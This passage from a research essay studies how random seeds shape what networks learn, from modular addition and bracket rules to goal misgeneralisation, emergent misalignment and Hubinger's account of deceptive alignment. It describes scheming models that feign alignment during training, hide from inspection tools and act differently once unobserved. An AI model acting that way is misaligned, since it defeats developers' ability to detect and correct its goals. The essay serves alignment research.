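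Prakash and Martin also found a sign of the decline in the network's weights. They randomly shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix, which should remove any learned pattern, and compared the result with the prediction of random-matrix theory. Before and just after grokking, the shuffled matrices matched the prediction. During anti-grokking, they contained unusually strong components, on average about five per layer in the modular addition network. Removing these components during further training raised the digit network's test accuracy from 50% to 64%, compared with 51% for continued training alone. The components therefore seem to contribute to the decline, but removing them reversed only part of it.

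The efficiency theory doesn't readily explain anti-grokking. With a fixed training set and some weight decay, a network that has found the more efficient circuit should keep it. The theory makes no clear prediction for the runs without weight decay. The modular addition result comes from only two runs, too few to estimate how often anti-grokking happens across seeds.

### What a held-out test can detect

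Unlike a different choice of frequencies, a failure to grok changes how a network answers unseen questions. Nanda and colleagues' five seeds used different waves, but all of them answered unseen pairs correctly, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. A network that has only memorised gets most unseen pairs wrong, so an ordinary held-out test detects it almost immediately. If it guesses at random modulo 113, its chance of getting two unseen questions right is less than 1 in 12,000. A partial failure takes a few more questions to detect. A network with 83% accuracy, like Varma and colleagues' semi-grokked one, would answer 20 random questions without a mistake only about 2% of the time.

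A developer can therefore test each run, discard those that fail and train again with another seed. The test has to use the final network, since accuracy can fall after an earlier success. It also needs questions that the network could not have answered from memory. Ootani split the ab + cd task between two networks, one for multiplying and one for adding, and trained each on 80 examples. With a weight decay of 0.1, all ten pairs passed on new four-digit questions, with an average accuracy of 89%. But the adding network's 80 examples covered 80% of the sums it could receive, so most of the new questions led to sums it had already seen. One pair was right on 97% of the questions that led to a familiar sum and on only 10% of the rest.

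## When the data leave the rule open, do seeds learn different rules or goals?

Suppose a network learns addition from a table of every pair of whole numbers whose sum is at most 999. None of these 500,500 sums is large enough to wrap around, so the table fits addition modulo 1000 and addition modulo 1111 equally well. The two rules disagree only outside the table. For example, 600 + 700 is 300 modulo 1000 but 189 modulo 1111. A held-out test drawn from the same table could detect memorising but would not reveal this difference, so networks trained from two seeds could answer every question correctly and still follow different rules.

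### Sums that never wrap around

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained transformers with about 300 million weights on this kind of table. Each number from 0 to 999 had its own token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. They used two training methods, AdamW and Muon, with two seeds for each and about 1,000 passes through the table.

The waves in the number embeddings differed between seeds and between methods. Fu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding, but the probes did no better than guessing. With AdamW, one seed grokked after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never fully fitted its training pairs and stayed at chance on the held-out ones. Some of the difference between seeds is therefore in whether the model learned the task at all,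 rather than in which working solution it found.

Fu and colleagues tested the networks on new sums, but these also came to at most 999. The experiment shows that representations depend on the seed, but leaves open whether different seeds would give different answers to larger sums, such as 600 + 700. One could find out by running the trained networks on the other 499,500 pairs and counting how many answers fit each modulus. The networks might also follow neither rule on these pairs.

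Splitting numbers into several tokens changes which rules fit the data. Fu and colleagues trained other networks to add numbers of up to nine digits, divided into chunks of three. In 123,600 + 456,700, the last chunks are 600 and 700, so the network has to write 300 and carry 1. Training on sums that wrap around at 1,000 in this way rules out modulus 1111. All four runs developed the same waves, and probes identified remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Another probe, which placed the numbers around a circle, identified the last digit of 84% of test numbers in a nine-digit network and 11% in a three-digit one. Guessing would get 10% right.

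Another experiment used six-digit addition throughout and changed only the tokens. The network learned the remainders when each number was split into three-digit chunks, but not when most numbers were a single token. This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. But wrap-around sums don't always make representations converge. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 16, where digits wrap around at 16, the waves had arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. They attribute this to 16 not being a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, as 10 and 15 are.

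Different waves also don't show that the training data left the rule open. Nanda and colleagues' table modulo 113 included sums that wrap around, and their seeds still used different frequencies. The waves may not be useful to the network either. In one experiment by Fu and colleagues, an LSTM, an older type of language network, had a stronger wave of period 10 in its embeddings than a transformer trained on the same text, but a probe couldn't recover the last digit from it.

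### Fine-tuned models that agree on the usual test

McCoy and colleagues provided early evidence about how seeds affect a model's answers, rather than its representations. They fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the fine-tuning examples, both set by the seed. On the usual test, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

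The diagnostic test, HANS, checks for shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The copies performed fairly consistently in five of its six main categories. In the sixth, where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. On one of the test's 30 narrower categories, it ranged from 4% to 76%. McCoy and colleagues had trained the copies on a standard collection of natural sentences that they had not designed to be ambiguous. It apparently contained too little evidence against the shortcut to eliminate it in every run.

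Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) later found an internal difference that matches this split. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, they mixed the weights of two fine-tuned models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. For some pairs the loss stayed low throughout. For others it rose sharply in between, so the two models lie in separate low-loss regions, or basins. The models formed clusters. On the sentence-implication task, models in one cluster behaved as if they ignored word order, while those in another used shortcuts based on sentence structure.

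*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that dividing McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies by their scores on the variable part of HANS gives essentially the same groups as dividing them by basin. A developer could in principle predict how a new copy would score by mixing its weights with those of a copy whose score is known and measuring the mixture's loss on ordinary examples. The method is less informative for networks that start from different random weights, since a barrier may appear between them just because their neurons are in a different order.

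Runs can generalise differently even when only the order of the training examples varies. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports results from five seeds for image models that judge whether two shapes are the same. The models started from fixed pretrained weights, so only the order of the training images varied. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most seeds scored well on three tests with unfamiliar kinds of image, but one seed in the first set-up and two in the second did much worse on all three. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens.

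### Word order or sentence structure?

Researchers can run a cleaner test with small transformers trained on artificial English, because they can control which rules fit the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model must move "does" to the front. It could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, a rule about word order, or the main clause's auxiliary, a rule about structure. All the training questions fit both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first moves "doesn't" and the second, the correct English rule, moves "does".

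The models also had a second task, copying statements. Copying doesn't require either rule, but whether the statements contained centre embedding determined which rule the models used for questions. In centre embedding, a clause such as "who doesn't sing" comes between the subject and its verb. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each mix of data, and every model was perfect on held-out questions of the familiar kind. None of the 50 seeds learned the structural rule when the copied statements contained no centre embedding, but the models strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement contained it.

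Qin and colleagues think centre embedding has this effect because the distance between subject and verb varies, which makes predicting words from their neighbours inefficient. A model that tracks sentence structure to copy such statements can then use that structure for questions too.

Seeds diverged most when the data contained both kinds of statement. When 10% of examples favoured the word-order rule, for instance, some runs settled at 100% accuracy on the unfamiliar questions and others at 0%. Many runs never settled, and their accuracy on unfamiliar questions kept swinging up and down even though their accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. The rule a researcher finds in such a run depends on when training stops as well as on the seed.

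The variety of sentence structures mattered too. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and varied how many different structures they had. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the models memorised, applying the structural rule only to the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and different seeds generalised differently. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the structural rule. So the seed matters mainly when variety is in a middle range, much as it did for grokking with different training set sizes.

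A second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, gave a similar result. The model could make the verb agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. When 5% of the training sentences had centre embedding, most seeds did worse than chance on one kind of unfamiliar sentence, which suggests that they followed the nearest noun. When 50% did, most seeds followed the subject on both kinds of unfamiliar sentence tested.

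### Can researchers predict the rule from inside the network?

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* looked for internal signs of the rule in 79 models that were trained with Qin and colleagues' recipe and differed essentially only in their seed. The researchers looked for an attention head that concentrates on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes its question. They used only familiar sentences, on which all the models give the same answers.

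Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those 59 mostly followed the structural rule on unfamiliar sentences. Among all models that mostly followed the rule, 85% had the head. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the structural rule, so predicting that rule for every model would be right 67% of the time. Predicting it for models with the head, and not for the others, would be right 72% of the time. The head carries information about behaviour that the usual test can't detect, but knowing whether a model has it improves a yes-or-no prediction only slightly.

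The same researchers also trained 270 transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could check whether a string has equally many opening and closing brackets, or whether the brackets are properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers tested the models on strings like "())(", which has two of each bracket but isn't properly nested. For each of 18 combinations of settings, they trained a model with every pairing of five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the examples. All the models were at least 99% accurate on the kind of string used in training.

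66 models accepted every test string, as counting requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as nesting requires. Many others fell in between. The number of layers and the weight decay had the largest influence, and no one-layer model learned nesting. But with the settings fixed, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the examples could change the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. The two had similar effects overall.

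Another 18 models accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket, although this rule would mislabel half of the invalid training strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. The researchers suspect that a circuit from early in training survived, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A list of the rules that fit the training data may therefore omit the rules that some seeds follow on other data.

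Attention heads were better predictors here. Some heads detect the positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, which never happens in a properly nested string. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head.

The researchers also tested how well this sign ranks unseen models. They measured how often a model that follows nesting ranks above one that doesn't, where guessing would score 0.50. The heads scored 0.85, while the settings alone scored 0.95. For combinations of settings missing from the data used to fit the predictors, the heads scored 0.73 and the settings only 0.54. The heads can also distinguish seeds trained in the same way, which the settings can't, since in every combination that produced widely varying results,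 models with these heads tended to reject more of the test strings.

The attention heads that predicted a model's rule did not always help carry it out. When the researchers made the attention uniform, models with one type of these heads followed nesting less, as expected if those heads helped. Models with the other type followed it more, so those heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted. In the question models, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

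### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reward to play simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the reward fitted both the goal of collecting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

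One way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence is to compare two explanations of an agent's path: it is pursuing some reward, or it is following a fixed policy with no aim. Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the first explanation makes the path more probable but the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world test, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck.

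Langosco and colleagues say that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several seeds, but the main text gives no figures for individual seeds. If they are right, CoinRun differs from the sentence and bracket tasks in that its seeds did not split between the two goals the training data left open. Training seems to favour moving right, perhaps because it is easier to learn than finding a coin. Comparing more seeds would then give false reassurance, because they would all learn the same wrong goal.

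One of their maze experiments seems more likely to produce different preferences across seeds. An agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently preferring colour to shape. The training reward favours neither feature, and the result comes from only one agent, so it doesn't show whether other seeds would have the same preference to the same degree.

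More varied training largely removes the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin much more often at test time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. By contrast, Qin and colleagues' models still learned the word-order rule when 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded. This may be because the randomly placed coins contradict the wrong goal, whereas the copied statements only make the structural rule easier to learn.

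Langosco and colleagues also compared two parts of the CoinRun agent, the actor, which chooses its moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. This fits the agent's neglect of the coin. But when they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, while the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction that it would stop. Because this compares two parts of one agent, it doesn't show whether internal differences between seeds predict different goals.

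### Language models trained into misaligned behaviour

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, including expressing a wish to take over the world. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, writing insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, behaving harmfully in general. It is less clear that such a model has acquired a goal, because these tests score what it writes, not what it pursues over many steps.

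*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. The models completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. To separate the effect of insecure code from damage that any fine-tuning can do, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. The table shows how many points lower the model fine-tuned on insecure code scored.

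| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in the first two models and inconsistent in the last three. But a significant result with one seed and not the other doesn't show that the seeds differ. Llama's drop of 0.99 with seed 100 is close to Qwen3-235B's drop of 1.02, which counts as misalignment. The insecure copy scored lower in all ten runs, so the results look more like variation in the strength of the effect than a split between aligned and misaligned seeds.

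Seed 200 gave the larger drop in all five models. If the seed set the same order of examples for every model, that order might be the reason. The pattern could also be luck, since by chance alone the same seed would give the larger drop in all five models about one time in 16.

Seeds also differed in when the misalignment appeared. Fine-tuning took 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with seed 100 but step 12 with seed 200. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds. A developer who stopped both Qwen runs at step 20 might have concluded that only one seed leads to misalignment. As with grokking, some apparent differences in outcome may be differences in timing.

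In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched more deliberately for better-aligned outcomes. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which change the size of the training steps over time. They then compared pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment gap shrank as they sampled more answers, so much of it was probably noise. They found no run that learned the financial advice as well as the others but avoided most of the broad misalignment. The experiment varied the schedule, not the seed, but it suggests that training may consistently lead to the unwanted solution, as in CoinRun. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one.

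Averages can hide differences between seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds but reports only the means. A mean misalignment rate of 20% could come from three runs at 20%, or from one at 60% and two at zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, using eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. It found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Two seeds with the same overall rate might also differ in this way.

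Internal measurements have had mixed success at predicting this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before the harmful fine-tuning, and could use it to predict 20–50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the answers were after it. But runs that start from the same model have identical activity before fine-tuning, so this measurement can't explain why runs with different seeds later diverge.

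*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked internal changes during fine-tuning, including the size of the gradients and the similarity of the weight updates. These measures sometimes changed when the model became misaligned, but not reliably. The model's behaviour was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a more encouraging result from Fierro and Roger, who could detect misalignment during training by comparing the weight updates with a known "misalignment direction", though so far only in models with about 7 billion weights. One could check whether such a measure can distinguish between seeds by fine-tuning the same model with many seeds and recording the measure for each before testing how the models behave.

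## Is diversity of algorithms a useful stand-in for diversity of goals?

Researchers can't yet read a goal from a model's weights, and training a large model from hundreds of seeds to compare the results would be very expensive. Small arithmetic networks are cheap to retrain and easy to analyze, but they have no goals. They could still stand in for systems that have goals, provided that whatever makes algorithms vary from run to run also makes goals vary.

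### One name for eight properties

Using diversity of algorithms as a stand-in for diversity of goals relies on an assumption set out in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022). The post divides path dependence into eight properties, one of which is how much runs with different seeds vary, both internally and in how they generalise. For more capable systems, Hebbar and Hubinger would also want to know whether goals and deceptiveness vary. They group the eight properties because they "hypothesize without proof" that the properties are correlated. If so, a kind of training that produces different algorithms from different seeds would probably produce different goals too.

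Modular addition gives a partial test, because the experiments on it bear on most of the eight properties.

| Property | Modular addition | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs differ from one another | Frequencies differ, but all grokked networks give the same answers | High for frequencies, none for answers |
| Changes to the set-up matter | A trainable embedding cuts the number of frequencies from all to a few | High |
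| Solutions form distinct clusters | Networks with learned attention cover a range from Pizza-like to Clock-like | Low |
| The early network predicts the final one | A frequency's initial strength correlates at 0.85 with how often it survives | High |
| Early interventions last | A frequency strengthened before training almost always survives | High |
| Early circuits survive | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Low |
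| A fixed formula predicts the outcome | Margin theory predicts the frequencies without an embedding, but not with one | Mixed |

On this task, the properties don't all vary together. That doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about a common factor across many tasks and architectures. But the first row is a problem for the stand-in, because the networks' internals vary a great deal while their answers don't vary at all.

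Hebbar and Hubinger also distinguish between predicting a final model from its own earlier state and predicting it from another run. They leave open whether more of one kind of predictability means less of the other. This trade-off does seem to hold for frequencies, since a run's initial embedding is a strong predictor of which frequencies it will keep, but another run's frequencies are almost no help.

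Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, commented under the post that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others not. He also thought it would always be easier to show that two models differ than that they are equivalent. A single input on which they disagree proves a difference, but a proof of equivalence has to cover basically every input. It also has to work at a more abstract level than the weights, which will almost never match. Evan Hubinger agreed that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and added that developers should treat it as something they can change.

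We can easily check whether two models agree on modular addition, because there are only 12,769 possible questions when p = 113. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. If two such models agree on a million randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about three in a million prompts of the same kind, but we learn almost nothing about other kinds of prompt.

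Neel Nanda, who led the study of the p = 113 network, suggested in another comment that researchers compare a set of GPT-2 models released by Stanford, which has five runs for each of two model sizes, with different seeds and 600 saved versions per run. He also noted that language models of many sizes suddenly develop induction heads, which are attention heads that help continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. He considered this some evidence against path dependence.

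Comparing seeds may also miss some path dependence. One commenter described a small network trained with an extra penalty on its weights for about 100 steps and then without it. The network learned a different boundary between two classes than it did with no penalty, and the difference lasted at least 5,000 steps. So even if nearly every seed gives the same result, a small change early in training could give a different one. Another participant preferred not to call this path dependence.

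### What would each kind of training imply for deception?

Hubinger (2022), in *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?*, applies the distinction to deceptive alignment, also known as scheming. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and does what its trainers want so that it can pursue its goal later. During training it behaves exactly like a model that shares the trainers' aims, so the training data can't determine which of the two will emerge. That depends on inductive biases.

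Suppose first that path dependence is high. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as running to the right in CoinRun. Improving a proxy further brings less and less reward, so training also improves the model's knowledge of the world, eventually including the fact that it is being trained. Hubinger considers three ways the model might reach perfect performance. Its proxies might become exactly right before it understands its situation. Training might replace the proxies with a pointer to whatever the trainers want, though such a pointer is hard to specify correctly. Or training might extend a proxy into a long-term goal, which would give the model its own reasons to perform well. Hubinger thinks the third path is the shortest.

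If he is right, every seed might produce a deceptive model, but the models might have different goals. Once a model is pretending to share the training objective, every long-term goal earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor a goal about gold coins over one about stamps. The model keeps whatever proxy goal it happened to have. Which frequencies a network learns is similarly left to chance, but a difference in goals would matter a great deal after training.

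When path dependence is low, all runs converge on essentially the same solution, and simplicity strongly influences which one. Hubinger treats a model as a description of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Deceptive and aligned models need the first two equally, so any difference in simplicity comes from the objective. An aligned model has to specify what the trainers want or how to find it out, whereas a deceptive model needs only some simple long-term goal, because it can work out what the trainers want as it goes along. This reasoning takes extra computation each time, so a preference for fast computation would count against the deceptive model, but Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more.

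Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, gives a more exact version of the low-path-dependence picture. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare two solutions, u and v. A learner that weighs all possible weights by how well they fit n examples prefers u to v by odds whose logarithm is approximately

n(L_v − L_u) + (λ_v − λ_u) log n

where L is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. If both fit the training data equally well, the first term vanishes and the odds are n raised to the power λ_v − λ_u. With a million examples and a difference in complexity of only 0.5, the simpler solution is favoured by 1,000 to 1. The simpler one can even win with a slightly higher loss, as long as n isn't too large.

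On this theory, seeds should rarely split between two rules unless the rules are almost equally complex. The bracket models split between counting and nesting when only the seed changed, which would mean either that these two rules are almost equally complex or that the path of training affects which one a model learns. We can't tell which from the formula, because it leaves out smaller terms and describes an idealised statistical learner, whereas real training moves step by step from one starting point.

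If path dependence is high, inspecting a model early in training can reveal something about the finished model, and a second run might turn out better than the first. But two laboratories following nearly the same recipe could get models with different goals. If path dependence is low, one run is a good guide to the others, so retraining with a new seed would just repeat any failure. High path dependence also seems helpful in a case from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers whether a language model remains a mere predictor of text after further training on people's ratings. The model begins as a predictor, so it is more likely to remain one if the starting point matters.

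Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence and expects deception by default whether path dependence is high or low. Kirk disagreed with several steps of his argument. He argued that extending a proxy into the long term might not be a small change, because the model would first need to be able to plan that far ahead. He also argued that if the model already represents the trainers' aim, training might point its goal at that aim just as easily. After talking to Hubinger, Kirk accepted the simplicity argument in the case of low path dependence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that arguments about the path may be irrelevant if training effectively compares finished types of model directly.

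Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network ends up with the exact algorithm whatever it was doing before. This is correct if we compare only the networks' answers. But he also points out that equal training performance does not determine whether runs learn the same algorithm or whether they generalise in the same way. In modular addition, runs can learn different algorithms and still generalise in the same way.

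### What the arithmetic networks can contribute

Modular addition proves that one training objective can have several solutions that work differently inside. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go further and argue that networks with equal training performance compute their outputs in essentially different ways and therefore generalise differently. The arithmetic networks support the first part of this argument in unusual detail. They can't show that different computations lead to different generalisation, because they leave no room for generalising differently.

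They also show how chance can have lasting effects. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that a feature learned early can "screen off" others that would do the same job. Kunin and colleagues' theory contains a precise example, in which once some neurons have learned a wave, the rest learn other waves. A proxy goal might work similarly, since an agent gains nothing by learning to look for the coin as long as running to the end of the level earns full reward. The comparison is looser for the lottery within a single neuron, where the frequencies at first grow independently.

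Small arithmetic models take little compute to train, so researchers can train enough of them to find rare outcomes. If one run in 1,000 learned a bad rule, ten runs would have a 1% chance of including at least one such run, and about 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance. McCracken and colleagues trained 100,000 small models to add, which would be infeasible with large language models.

The most practical benefit is probably for testing tools that measure whether two networks work in the same way. Researchers can try these tools on networks whose workings are already known. Such tests have exposed some weak measures, including gradient symmetricity, which is very sensitive to small asymmetries. A measure that fails on a network with 512 neurons is unlikely to work on a model with billions of weights.

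### How serious are the objections?

The most basic objection is that perfect adders never disagree on a valid question, so no difference between them can predict a disagreement. The complete addition table therefore can't provide evidence about goals, but it is useful as a control. If a tool reports an important difference between two perfect adders, that difference doesn't affect their answers, and we should want to know how often this happens. If a whole kind of question is left out of training, the models can disagree on those questions, and the objection no longer applies.

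Much of the variation in frequency is also just relabelling, and renaming a network's numbers hardly gives it a new algorithm. But relabelling can't turn every set of frequencies into every other, and in S5 it can't turn a representation into one of a different size. Relabelled copies also differ in how far their most likely wrong answers are from the right one, so if noise damaged two copies in the same way, they would tend to make different mistakes.

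For Clock and Pizza, the architecture has more influence than the seed. For the bracket models, settings also matter most. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* found that LSTMs consistently learn the nesting rule on a bracket task, while transformers vary with their settings and seeds. So an experiment that varies only the seed may miss the larger source of variation. This is partly good news for safety, because developers can choose the architecture. But chance still has an effect when the settings are fixed, as the networks with learned attention show.

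A harder problem is that the number of algorithms depends on the level of description, so someone could find as much or as little diversity as they liked by choosing how closely to look. The best reply is to use the coarsest description that still predicts what a network does on unfamiliar inputs. For a complete addition table, one class is enough. For the bracket models, the description has to separate counting from nesting, but may not need to specify which layer performs the computation. However, researchers can only find the right level by testing the behaviour of at least some of the models.

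The hardest objection to answer is that we recognise a goal by what a system does across new situations, and a model that adds numbers doesn't aim at anything. Tasks whose training data fits more than one rule partly answer this, because different seeds learn rules that disagree on new inputs. But a rule for classifying bracket sequences is still not a goal. A model with a goal would find different ways to reach the same result when circumstances changed, and it might change its behaviour if it suspected it was being tested.

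The last possibility also limits how well tests on small networks can validate a tool. As Hubinger points out, a deceptive model would have reason to hide from the tools used to inspect it, and a network trained to add does not. He suggests inspecting models early, while they have only proxies and no reason to hide. That helps only if what is found early persists, and persistence is another property on Hebbar and Hubinger's list.

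### Which combination matters for scheming?

Two trained networks may or may not share a mechanism, and may or may not behave alike off-distribution. The known cases fall into the four combinations as follows.

| | Same off-distribution behaviour | Different off-distribution behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Same mechanism** | Nanda and colleagues' five seeds, which all use Fourier multiplication | Question models that share an attention head for the main auxiliary but follow different rules |
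| **Different mechanism** | Clock and Pizza; S5 networks with different representations | Bracket models that count and bracket models that check nesting; permutation models that differ in accuracy on long sequences |

The arithmetic examples are all on the left only because the usual task has no valid questions outside the table. Some cases would also change rows if we described the mechanism at a different level. Clock and Pizza belong in the top row if adding waves of several frequencies counts as the mechanism, and the five seeds belong in the bottom row if the frequencies themselves count.

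The top right cell would be empty if "same mechanism" meant the same weights, since identical networks respond identically to every input, apart from rounding. Cases appear there because the description of the mechanism leaves something out. Of the 59 question models with the predictive head, 14 did not mostly follow the structural rule. In the bracket task, researchers can watch a mechanism change its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* identified "sign-matching" heads, which on familiar strings attend to badly nested positions only if the string has more closing than opening brackets. The unfamiliar strings have equal numbers of each, so these heads should ignore the badly nested positions, but a quarter of them consistently attended to those positions.

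The bottom right cell is the one that matters for scheming. An aligned model and a scheming one perform equally well in training, but they have different objectives and act differently once they can act without correction. In Hubinger's account, they share the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, so most of their internal mechanisms might match. Someone who described the two models without their objectives would put them in the top right cell and conclude that they worked the same way.

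Clock and Pizza are a poor model of scheming because they reach the same answer by different methods, while an aligned and a scheming model might use nearly the same methods to pursue different goals. The amount of internal diversity is not a good measure of risk by itself, since a small difference in mechanism can be more dangerous than a large one. We need to know which internal differences go with differences in behaviour.

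The bracket models are a closer match, but they are easier to inspect than a schemer would be, because the researchers know exactly which strings separate the two rules and can test as many as they like. The situations that would distinguish a scheming model are those in which it believes it can get away with something. Hubinger expects staged opportunities of this kind to catch some early deceptive models but to stop working as models get better at recognising them.

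### An experiment to measure the link

The bracket study is the closest existing attempt to predict off-distribution behaviour from internals. A larger version could measure how strongly the two are linked when only the seed varies. Researchers could train a two-layer transformer, using settings under which different seeds are known to produce different results, with every pairing of 40 seeds for the initial weights and 25 for the order of the examples, for a total of 1,000 runs. The training strings would again fit both the counting rule and the nesting rule.

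The task needs to be one on which different seeds learn different solutions, and ambiguous data don't guarantee that. Suppose an adding network received its second number twice, through two separate sets of weights. It could learn to add either copy to the first number. But because the copies always match in training, both sets of weights would receive identical updates. Weight decay would gradually remove any initial difference between them, and every seed would end up using both copies equally.

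After training, one team would classify the networks using only familiar strings. It could record which attention heads track badly nested positions and in which layer, whether mixing two networks' weights keeps the loss low, and how similar the networks' internal activity is. It would also predict each network's behaviour and publish the predictions before anyone ran the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability. It also suggests a measurement the team could add, the stability of a model's outputs when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter.

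A second team would then run the test, which could be exhaustive for strings of length 20. Of the 184,756 strings with ten brackets of each kind, 16,796 are properly nested, so the rules disagree on the other 167,960. Testing all of these would show whether a network follows one of the two rules, some third rule, or no simple rule. A sample of longer strings would show whether the same behaviour holds at other lengths.

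To measure the link, let M be a network's internal class and B the rule it follows. The uncertainty about B, in bits, is its entropy H(B), and H(B | M) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know M. The strength of the link is

1 − H(B | M) / H(B)

which is 0 if the internal class carries no information about behaviour and 1 if it settles the matter. For perfect adders H(B) is zero, so the link is undefined, however many algorithms we count. For the 79 question models, the uncertainty is 0.91 bits before one checks for the predictive head and 0.84 bits afterwards, which gives a link of only about 9%.

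If the description is so fine that every run gets its own class, H(B | M) is zero and the link looks perfect, but the classes can't be used to predict anything about a new run. The team should therefore fit its predictions on some seeds and score them on others, with no initial weights or data orders shared between the two groups. The team can use the same test to choose the level of description, because a level that is too fine will fail on new seeds and one that is too coarse will miss differences in behaviour.

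More runs would also make the accuracy estimate more precise. With 79 models, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about five percentage points, as large as the head's advantage over always guessing the structural rule. With 1,000 independent runs, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. In practice it would be somewhat higher, since runs that share initial weights or a data order may resemble one another.

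The experiment would also need simpler predictors for comparison, such as the final training loss, the size of the weights and the logits on familiar strings. If the logits predicted the rule as well as the attention heads did, there would be little reason to study the mechanism. A second set of runs could also train on a few strings that satisfy only the counting rule. Seeds should then agree much more often about the unfamiliar strings. If their internals still varied as much as before, most of that variation would be unrelated to the rule.

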